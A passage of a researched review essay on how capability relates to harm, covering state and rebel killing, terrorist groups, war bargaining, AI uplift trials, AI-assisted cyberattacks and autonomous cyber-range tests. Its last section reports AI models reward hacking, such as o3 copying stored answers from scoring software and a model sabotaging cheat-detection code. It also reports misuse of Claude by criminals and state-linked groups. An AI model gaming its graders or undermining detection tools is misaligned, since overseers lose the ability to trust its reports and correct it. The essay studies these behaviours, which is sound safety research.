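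Other results also suggest that strong dictatorships killed deliberately. Greater state capacity was associated with more killings that targeted ethnic groups, but not with more killings of other kinds. It was also associated with more disappearances, but not with more torture or political imprisonment. Chae infers that these governments mainly wanted to get rid of people they considered undesirable.

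There is less evidence that weak armies kill because they lose control. Chae's score measures money and manpower, not whether officers can control their troops. A separate measure, of how well a state's bureaucracy works, is a closer proxy for that control. Better bureaucracy had no clear effect on one-sided violence as a whole, but it may have reduced killings that did not target an ethnic group. If so, good administration prevents undisciplined killing better than firepower does.

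The study is also observational. A dictator who plans a campaign against a minority may build up the army years in advance, so the plan could explain both the army's strength and the killing. Chae used the previous year's capacity to limit this problem, but one year may be too short. The results also depend somewhat on the measure of capacity, since total military spending predicted killings of ethnic groups but spending per soldier did not. The main analysis records only whether a government passed the threshold of 25 deaths, so it treats a massacre of 30 people like a genocide. A further model of the number of deaths gave a similar pattern.

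### Rebels and the people they live among

Rebels usually depend on civilians for food, shelter, recruits and information, which they can get by offering rewards or making threats. Wood (2010), in *Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians*, argues that a strong group can protect its supporters, give them other benefits and punish only those who betray it, while a weak group has little to offer and so relies on violence. Wood tested the argument with Uppsala's data and found that more capable groups killed fewer civilians.

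This difference was larger where governments used indiscriminate violence. There, weak groups sharply increased their own violence against civilians, while strong groups used less. Wood argues that a brutal government drives people towards anyone who can protect them. Strong rebels can then win support easily, but weak ones cannot convincingly promise protection.

Strength thus seems to restrain rebels but not dictators. Both results make sense if armed organisations spare the people whose support they need. A rebel group that does not need the local population, or wants it gone, would then be likely to behave more like one of Chae's dictatorships. Even if stronger rebel groups are more restrained on average, the massacre at El Fasher shows that a strong non-state force can kill civilians on an enormous scale.

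People often say something similar about terrorism, calling it a "weapon of the weak". In 1981 the political scientist Martha Crenshaw described this observation as "hackneyed but apt" (quoted in Young, *Weapon of the Weak?*). Fortna tested the claim on rebel groups in civil wars and found very little support for it (*Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, 2023).

Fortna counted only deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as a bomb on a bus or in a market. These attacks are easier to carry out than an assassination or a raid on a barracks, so the idea should be easiest to confirm for them. The study covers all rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013 and measures their strength in many ways, including fighting capacity compared with the government's, popular support and control of territory. None of these measures had a consistent, statistically significant relationship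 with terrorism.

Fortna's *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*, a summary for general readers, lists some partial exceptions. The very few groups that were as strong as their governments seemed less likely to use terrorism, though al-Shabaab in Somalia was strong and used it. In ethnic conflicts, groups with less popular support killed more people through terrorism but did not carry out more attacks. Other results point the opposite way. Groups on the verge of defeat may have been less likely to use terrorism, and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the only rebels in recent decades with both air and naval forces, were notorious for it.

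Wood and Fortna studied different kinds of killing, so their findings only seem to contradict each other. Wood's theory explains violence meant to force civilians to cooperate or to stop them from helping the enemy, which Fortna left out. A weak group may well murder suspected informers more often than a strong one without planting more bombs in markets.

Fortna's sample also contains only groups that were strong enough to fight a civil war, so it cannot show whether such groups use terrorism more or less than small cells that never fight one. Researchers need data on terrorist organisations of every size to make that comparison.

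### How terrorist groups grow

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, used a database of attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and could link 10,335 of them to 910 organisations. They measured each group's experience by the number of attacks it had made so far, and compared groups with the same experience even if they reached it in different years.

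Experienced groups attacked much more often. After a group's first attack, the median delay before the next was 124 days. By the 12th attack it was 35 days, and by the 25th it was 21. Groups that made 12 attacks took a median of 4.4 years to reach the 12th.

Clauset and Gleditsch describe the trend with a formula,

Δt ≈ Ck^(−β)

where Δt is the typical delay after a group's kth attack and C is the typical delay after its first. The exponent β measures how fast the delays shrink, and they estimated it at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1. If β is exactly 1, the delay after the tenth attack is one-tenth of the delay after the first. The medians above fall more slowly than that, since 124 divided by 12 is about 10 days, not 35. Part of the reason is that the database records only dates, so no delay can be shorter than a day.

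Clauset and Gleditsch's explanation is that attacks attract recruits, who form new cells. If a cell needs 120 days to prepare an attack, a group with one cell attacks every 120 days, and a group with four cells attacks every 30 days on average, even if nobody in it has become better at planning. They simulated 10,000 imaginary organisations that grew in this way, and the delays between attacks shrank in proportion to 1/k. They concluded that growth matters more than learning, which would mean that the capability that increases is manpower rather than skill.

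They checked this against experts' estimates of each group's peak size. The estimates were rough, with categories such as 100 to 1,000 members, and only 80 of the groups had made the two deadly attacks needed for the analysis. Even so, larger groups had made a greater number of deadly attacks, with shorter delays between them.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from selection, as it can with pilots. A group that attacks once a month makes its 25th attack after two years. One that attacks every ten months would need 20 years, and the police may break it up first. Only 23 percent of the groups made more than ten attacks, so the later medians come from an unusually active minority. But if selection were the whole explanation, about as many groups should have slowed down as sped up, and Clauset and Gleditsch found none that steadily slowed down.

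Attacks did not become deadlier as groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous attacks killed 5.1. The difference is small enough to be chance. Across all groups, experience had almost no correlation with the number of deaths per deadly attack (r = −0.024). A group's size did not predict how many people its worst attack killed either, once Clauset and Gleditsch adjusted for how often it attacked. They adjusted for this because a group that attacks 100 times has more chances of a very deadly attack than a group that attacks five times.

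They concluded that small, inexperienced groups are just as likely as large ones to carry out an extremely severe attack. This may be too strong, because deaths from terrorism roughly follow a *power law*, in which most attacks kill few people and a handful kill hundreds or thousands. Those few attacks strongly affect any average, so a study could miss a moderate effect of experience. The evidence still counts against the idea that experience makes a typical attack much deadlier.

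### Total deaths and deaths per attack

Four years earlier, Asal and Rethemeyer (2008) had asked in *The Nature of the Beast* why some terrorist organisations are much deadlier than others. Using the same database of attacks, they found that groups were more lethal if they were larger, controlled territory or had more connections to other groups. Ideology mattered too, but a group's age and state sponsorship did not.

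The apparent disagreement about size mostly disappears when total deaths are separated from deaths per attack. Asal and Rethemeyer sought to explain the total number of people a group killed. *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, a later paper by Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer, also uses a total, the number of people a group kills in a year. By these measures, a large group can be more lethal simply because it attacks more often, which is how Clauset and Gleditsch interpret Asal and Rethemeyer's result.

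Suppose one group attacks every 124 days, and another attacks every 21 days but kills a quarter fewer people per attack. The second group will still kill about four and a half times as many people a year.

The two teams' results on age and experience are also compatible, because Clauset and Gleditsch measured experience in attacks, not years. By that measure, a group that has existed for 30 years but attacked only three times is inexperienced.

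Size may also affect whether a group kills anyone at all. In Asal and Rethemeyer's companion paper, *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (2008), larger groups and those with more allies were more likely to kill. Leftist, anarchist and environmentalist groups were far less likely to kill than groups with religious ideologies, so whether a group kills also depends partly on its intentions.

| What researchers measured | Larger groups, compared with smaller ones | Study |
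|---|---|---|
| Whether the group kills anyone | More likely to kill | Asal and Rethemeyer |
| Time between deadly attacks | Shorter | Clauset and Gleditsch |
| Deaths in the group's worst attack, allowing for how often it attacks | No clear difference | Clauset and Gleditsch |
| Total deaths | More | Asal and Rethemeyer |

This table omits an important quantity, how often attacks fail. Clauset and Gleditsch compare deaths only in attacks that killed someone, so their comparison cannot show whether skilled groups fail less often. An experienced group might have fewer duds yet kill the same number of people with each bomb that explodes.

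Deaths per attack may also differ between groups for reasons other than size. Asal and colleagues argue that allied groups share weapons, intelligence and bomb-making expertise, which should make individual attacks deadlier as well as more frequent. *Is Islamist Terrorism More Dangerous?* attributes differences in casualties per attack to groups' organisation and goals, and distinguishes groups that behave like national liberation movements from those affiliated with the global al-Qaeda network. Clauset and Gleditsch found no systematic effect of ideology on deaths per attack, but they put all religious groups in one category, which could hide differences among them.

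### A rich cult with trained scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had far more resources than most terrorist groups. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by some estimates, and members with scientific degrees. Its leaders wanted to kill on a huge scale and spent years trying to make weapons to do it.

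The results fell far short of what the cult wanted. Nobody is known to have died from its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. Its nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. A month after the Tokyo attack, two former American soldiers with little money and no scientific training killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a home-made truck bomb.

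Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a study published in 2011. They concluded that the cult's rigid hierarchy had helped it to start ambitious weapons programmes but had also misdirected them. Aum's money and its members' degrees made it look more capable than it was, because making such weapons work also took practical know-how. A degree in a related subject does not provide that know-how, which people usually gain through long experience.

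Aum's case fits the model in which an attacker must complete many steps, but it does not show how hard the task would be for others. Aum might have killed many more people if it had made a few better decisions, and a later group might find the know-how Aum lacked, possibly with the help of AI.

Mass killing does not require advanced technology. In Rwanda, many of the killers used machetes and clubs. Unlike Aum, the organisers controlled a state, with its officials, soldiers and radio stations, and had large numbers of people willing to take part.

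### Wars that both sides expect to win

Governments that want something from each other usually have an alternative to war, because fighting destroys things they could have divided. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used this idea to ask why wars happen at all. In a simple version of his argument, two states dispute a territory. State A believes it would win a war with probability a, and state B believes it would win with probability b. Each would suffer losses from fighting equal to a fraction c of the territory's value.

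State A will accept any deal that gives it at least a − c of the territory, and B will accept any that gives it at least b − c. A peaceful deal therefore exists as long as

a + b − 2c ≤ 1

If both sides judge their chances correctly, a and b add up to 1 and a deal always exists. The stronger state gets the larger share without fighting, which may be unjust but causes no deaths. Suppose instead that the two sides are equally strong, that each thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, and that each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the territory by fighting. Each will insist on at least 55 percent, so no division can satisfy both.

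In *Is military incompetence adaptive?*, Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen use "military incompetence" to mean a failure to judge the chance of winning. They note that clearly weaker forces often fight even when they have nonviolent options. An army can be incompetent in this sense and still be very good at killing, because the term refers to poor understanding, not a lack of fighting skill.

In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues published *Overconfidence in wargames*, an experiment on such misjudgements. About 200 volunteers played a computer game in pairs. Each player led an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds and could negotiate, build up an army or attack. Before the game, players predicted how well they would do compared with the other participants.

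On average, the players were overconfident, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Testosterone was related to expectations of success across the whole group, but not among men or women separately, so the researchers could not distinguish its effect from those of other differences between the sexes.

The experiment supports the idea that overconfidence leads to war but does not prove it. The researchers measured the players' confidence without changing it, so aggressive people may simply have been both more confident and more willing to attack. A stronger test would be to give randomly chosen players false encouragement and see whether they attacked more. The players also risked no lives and decided alone, whereas a head of government has generals and intelligence services who can correct or repeat a mistake.

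Overconfidence can also sometimes benefit a state. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) explores how, using a computer model of competing states. A confident state may seize opportunities that a cautious one would miss, or bluff an opponent into giving way. If such states win often enough, leaders may not learn to be more realistic. Overconfidence can still increase harm overall, because it makes wars more frequent and more costly.

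The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 illustrates how capability can prolong a war that began with a misjudgement. Russian planners reportedly expected to take Kyiv within days. They were wrong, but Russia had the soldiers, factories and money to keep fighting, and Ukraine had enough of its own resources and foreign weapons to resist. A state with a small, poorly supplied army that made the same mistake would probably have had to stop much sooner.

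Capability can also make such mistakes less likely to start a war. In the example of the two states, if losses from fighting rise from 10 to 20 percent for each state, each demands only 45 percent, and a deal becomes possible again even though both are as overconfident as before. Nuclear deterrence follows the same logic. With deadlier weapons, it takes a larger misjudgement to start a war, but a war that does start kills more people.

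## People who use AI to do harm: novices and experts

Aum Shinrikyo had money and science graduates but lacked the practical know-how to make its weapons work. An AI model might supply some of that know-how to groups like Aum and to people who start with much less. It might also help skilled attackers work faster. Whether AI adds more harm by helping less skilled attackers or skilled ones depends on how much each group gains from it, how many attackers are in each group and how much damage they can do.

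### Measuring uplift

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Researchers can measure it with a randomised trial. They recruit people with similar backgrounds, assign them at random to work with or without AI, and compare the share of each group that completes a harmless version of the task. The success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it is the *risk ratio*. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate. Random assignment prevents the self-selection that made the race drivers' crash records hard to interpret.

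A large relative increase in the chance of success need not mean much extra harm. Suppose there are 10,000 malicious novices for every malicious expert. AI raises each novice's chance of success tenfold, from one in a million to ten in a million, but only doubles the expert's, from 10 to 20 percent. We would then expect 0.09 extra successes from all the novices together and 0.1 from the single expert. Two trials published in 2026 measured uplift for novices but not for experts.

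### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that model how a biologist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a stocked laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them how to do the tasks.

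One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

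The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. At the rates Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

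A factor of 1.4 could compound over a long project. If it applied separately to each of five steps, AI would multiply the chance of completing them all by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. That did not happen in the trial, where the pooled estimate for the three core tasks was only 1.3. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which more than half of the group without AI also managed. In a harder task, assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes.

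Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and the AI group came to see AI as less useful as the trial went on. These results fit the idea that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and practising, though participants may also have been poor at getting good answers from the models.

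Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 in August 2025, when the trial was more than half over. By December 2026 the leading models were more than a year newer, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The AI group was about three and a half times as accurate, not 4.16 times as the paper states, because the 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds. On a virology test, the average score rose from 5 to 28 percent. With AI, novices often scored close to or above human experts.

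AI therefore seems to have helped much more with on-screen tasks than with laboratory work, although the two trials can't be compared exactly because they used different people and tasks. A developer that tested only whether a model can answer hard questions would probably overestimate how much it helps a novice to make something.

### How a developer judges the risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model from June 2026, considers two dangers separately. The first is that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic finds this hard to rule out, so it treats the model as if it had that ability, adds safeguards, and calls the remaining risk low "but still not negligible".

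The other danger is that the model might replace the few specialists who could develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 5 cannot replace them and gives only limited help to people who could not develop such weapons themselves. Anthropic is less sure how much the model might speed up the work of people who already have expertise.

The reassuring statement about unskilled people therefore covers new weapons but not known ones. Anthropic also ran no uplift trial on Sonnet 5, because it already had more capable models. Instead, it used automated tests of what the model can do by itself, and had to infer from the results what a person could do with the model's help.

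There are good reasons to be less sure about experts. They can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and they may already have a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that these advantages could explain why other studies have found AI useful to trained researchers.

### NotPetya, a cyberattack before AI

Cyberattacks need no laboratory, so AI could change them sooner than attacks that do. To judge how much AI has changed them, we need to know what skilled attackers could do without it. On 27 June 2017, a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but victims who paid did not get their files back.

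NotPetya's victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, an oil company controlled by the Russian state. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

Like Morris's worm, NotPetya spread much further than its apparent purpose required. The attack on Ukraine was deliberate, but its makers may have misjudged how far the program would spread, or they may not have cared. If they misjudged it, the worldwide damage was partly an error. Either way, it took capable people to build a program that could do so much harm.

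### Criminals and state-linked groups with AI

Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a criminal who used Anthropic's model Claude to develop and sell ransomware and apparently depended on AI to do it. In another case, people who could not write basic code used AI to get and keep jobs at technology companies. Anthropic linked them to North Korea, so a state-linked operation can also rely on unskilled people.

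Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares some of them with the ransomware seller and with an espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025.

| Attacker | Apparent skill | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Low | Whoever the buyers chose | Sold packages for $400 to $1,200 |
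| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Mixed | Companies, including a technology provider and an airline | Stole over a terabyte of data from one company, including millions of payment card records |
| Russian state-linked espionage group | High | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
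| Suspected state-sponsored group, November 2025 | High, especially at automating attacks | Governments and critical infrastructure in several countries | Broke into some of them |

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It says that a political activist, criminals and a state operator ran separate campaigns that would each have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is good evidence that a few people can now do the work of a large team, but weaker evidence that beginners can. Anthropic calls some of the criminals "advanced", and ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, although one suspected affiliate carelessly exposed some of their own servers and passwords. There was also no control group, so no one knows how these people would have done without AI.

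Many attackers also fall between beginner and professional. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's report describes a group of Chinese undergraduates who were making tools to exploit software flaws.

The criminals and the Russian group differed more in their aims than in how much they stole. The criminals took data they could sell or use for extortion. The Russian group looked for military information and spent several days studying one drone's vision system. Stolen drone designs might do more harm in a war than millions of stolen card numbers, but counts of stolen records don't measure that harm. None of these cases has a damage estimate close to NotPetya's.

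### Whether skill still predicts danger

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined how attackers' skill related to risk in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow. The score originally included the attacker's skill. When they removed skill from the score, its correlation with the rest was only 0.28, so it explained about 8 percent of the variation.

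The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people of low and moderate skill using AI during live break-ins, not only to prepare for them.

Skilled attackers may still do more damage than unskilled ones, despite the low correlation. The score measures how worrying someone's use of AI is, and Guru and colleagues say it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An expert who needs little help from the model could score low and still do great damage. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use others. If so, the most skilled attackers are missing from the data.

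Security agencies can see attacks made with any model. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attacks had become cheaper largely because of free hacking software combined with cheap models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But it also said the attackers were using only known weaknesses, their tools were easy to detect, and ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

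The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will change the speed and scale of attacks more than the attackers' goals. In the formula for total harm, this mostly increases exposure, because each attacker can try more targets.

It is often impossible to tell whether such an attack is the work of a novice or an expert. In October 2026, a cyberattack on the European Commission reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll, for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) names the reported tool as Artex, a free program that the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use. The Commission has not named the attacker. Investigators used to treat sophisticated methods as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic says this is no longer reliable. As more people use the same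 tools, it will become harder to tell how much damage weak and strong attackers each cause.

### A model that attacks by itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one, a well-protected network with no planted way in.

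GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

The Institute gave the models only the goal of gaining control of the network's research section. The models worked out the rest through original security research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

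Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic security software, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. This matters because the NCSC finds AI-driven attacks easy to detect. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the Institute had intended. But the Institute thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

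Other tests also show rapid progress, but with clear limits. In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. But if a model can complete an attack when given only a goal, novices stand to gain the most, because they had almost no chance of succeeding without it. Novices and experts could then both expect to succeed about as often as the model does alone, though an expert might do better by choosing the target well or guiding the model when it gets stuck.

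Members of the public cannot simply use these models as the Institute did, because OpenAI's public versions have safeguards. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten against Astra would still have a 59 percent chance that at least one would work. In practice, a model that refuses one request will probably refuse similar ones, and OpenAI puts stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. A long attack also requires the model to comply with many requests.

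### How soon people can download such models

These safeguards are much less effective once people can download a model, because users can remove its restrictions and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor or ban them. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best models overall in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025 and found a narrower one in later tests.

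GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If the lag stays at six or seven months, anyone with enough computing power could run a model with similar hacking ability by about June 2027. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in ability, such as Claude Mythos Preview's. The lag could grow if those jumps are harder to copy, or shrink if a leading model leaks.

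By then, the largest developers should have better models, which could help defenders (the performance effect). But defenders still have to find and repair the weaknesses and install the repairs before attackers arrive. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's AI could break the systems it is supposed to protect, while an attacker has less to lose from mistakes.

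### Motive, materials and practice

Even a novice with an excellent model needs a reason to attack, the necessary materials and enough practical skill. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) examines these obstacles for the most extreme case, terrorists who want to destroy humanity. It argues that a few of the world's eight billion people will certainly want to. However, such an attack is much easier for a group than for one person. The group's members would need to share the wish, and few ideologies call for the end of the world.

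AI may weaken this obstacle. If it lets one person do the work of ten, a would-be mass killer no longer has to find nine others who agree, any of whom might go to the police. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote before the current models existed, but they saw a similar trend in biotechnology, which they call "deskilling", in which new tools reduce the education and experience people need. By 2017, for example, a small team at the University of Alberta in Canada had made the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox that does not harm people. The team's members were professional scientists, though, so the example does not show that a beginner could do such work.

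They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or a global collapse in the near to medium term. But an attack could kill a million people without coming close to either outcome.

Active Site's trial left out one of these obstacles, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. A novice working alone would have to obtain them first, and so would probably succeed less often than the participants. The trial didn't test whether AI would help much with obtaining them. The participants' low success rates, with or without AI, suggest that a lack of hands-on skill was still a serious barrier for novices in 2025.

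These obstacles are much smaller for cybercrime. Many people want money, the materials are a computer and access to a model, and the model can do much of the practical work. The main remaining obstacles are the safeguards on the best models, the precautions of potential victims, and the difficulty of profiting from stolen data without getting caught. Unskilled people therefore probably have more to gain from AI in cybercrime than in biology, where trained people with laboratories can make better use of its advice.

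This conclusion about biology rests on indirect evidence, because Active Site's trial left out experts. An earlier randomised study at OpenAI, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2024), included 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. The experts gained slightly more from AI than the students, but neither gain was statistically significant, and the study tested written answers instead of laboratory work. Researchers could test the conclusion by repeating Active Site's trial with current models and adding trained biologists, giving AI to half of them. The biologists would need harder tasks, since people who already succeed nearly every time have little room to improve.

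## Experiments on AI models: which errors shrink with capability

An AI model can also do harm by making a mistake, even when no user is malicious. Researchers can study these mistakes more closely than they can study a pilot's or a surgeon's. They can give one model the same task 30 times and compare the results, or train a small and a large model on the same data, to see which errors become rarer as models become more capable.

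### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play a simple video game in which the player runs past pits and monsters and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

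The program was skilled enough to avoid falling into pits, but it had learned to run to the end of the level rather than fetch the coin, because both worked equally well in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a more harmful error in *Goal Misgeneralisation*. A program had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow another player who knew the order. When the researchers replaced that player with one who chose the wrong order, the program still followed and lost points it could have kept by standing still.

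In both experiments the reward was correct. In *reward misspecification*, the developer rewards something slightly different from what they want, and the system may learn to collect the reward without doing the job (*reward hacking*). More skill does not fix either problem by itself, so both add to the residual failure rate. More varied training can help if the developer knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that the program missed the coin less often if they had moved it in a small share of the training levels.

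### Better agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether capability makes reward hacking worse. They used four simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic response, and wrote nine flawed rewards for them. They made their agents more capable in several ways, such as by using larger neural networks or training them longer. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true aim.

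In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true aim was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, while those with large networks kept their own cars waiting so that everyone else could drive at full speed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 cars all travel at 70 km/h if ten of them merge, but that the other 90 travel at 90 km/h if those ten stay stopped. The average speed is 70 km/h in the first case and 81 km/h in the second, so the agent gets a better score in the second case even though ten cars never arrive.

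Sometimes the change was abrupt. Agents up to a certain size behaved acceptably, but somewhat larger ones did much worse on the true aim. A developer who had tested only the smaller agents would have had no warning of the drop.

The experiment is several years old, and its agents were tiny compared with current models. Pan and colleagues also chose the flaws themselves, so they could not show how often developers make such mistakes by accident. But they did show that harm can rise with capability even when nobody gives the agent more work or more dangerous work.

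### Reward hacking in language models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes several cases of the same behaviour in leading language models. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster program. It searched the scoring software, found the correct answer already stored there, and returned that instead of computing it.

METR found reward hacking in about 30 percent of o3's attempts at a set of AI research tasks, where the model could see how the scoring worked, but in less than 1 percent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks, so opportunity mattered a great deal. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such tricks were what the user wanted, it said no all ten times. Telling the model more about the user's wishes might therefore not have helped, although a model that answers a question correctly may still fail to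 use the answer while it works.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to work on software for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the software 12 percent of the time. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

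Reward hacking can decrease from one model to the next. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65 percent less likely to take such shortcuts than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. The figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, on tasks chosen because they invite shortcuts. It suggests that training can reduce reward hacking faster than capability increases it.

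The problem has not gone away, however. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an automated grader will like, but bad at working out what the user wants. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a measurement, but the model ranks near the top.

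### The hot mess theory

The most frightening stories about wrong goals assume that a very capable AI would pursue one goal consistently. In the standard example, a company asks an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world to do so. In an essay questioning this assumption, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People, for example, are more intelligent than other animals, yet they want incompatible things and sabotage their own plans. If the theory is right, AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to take over the world.

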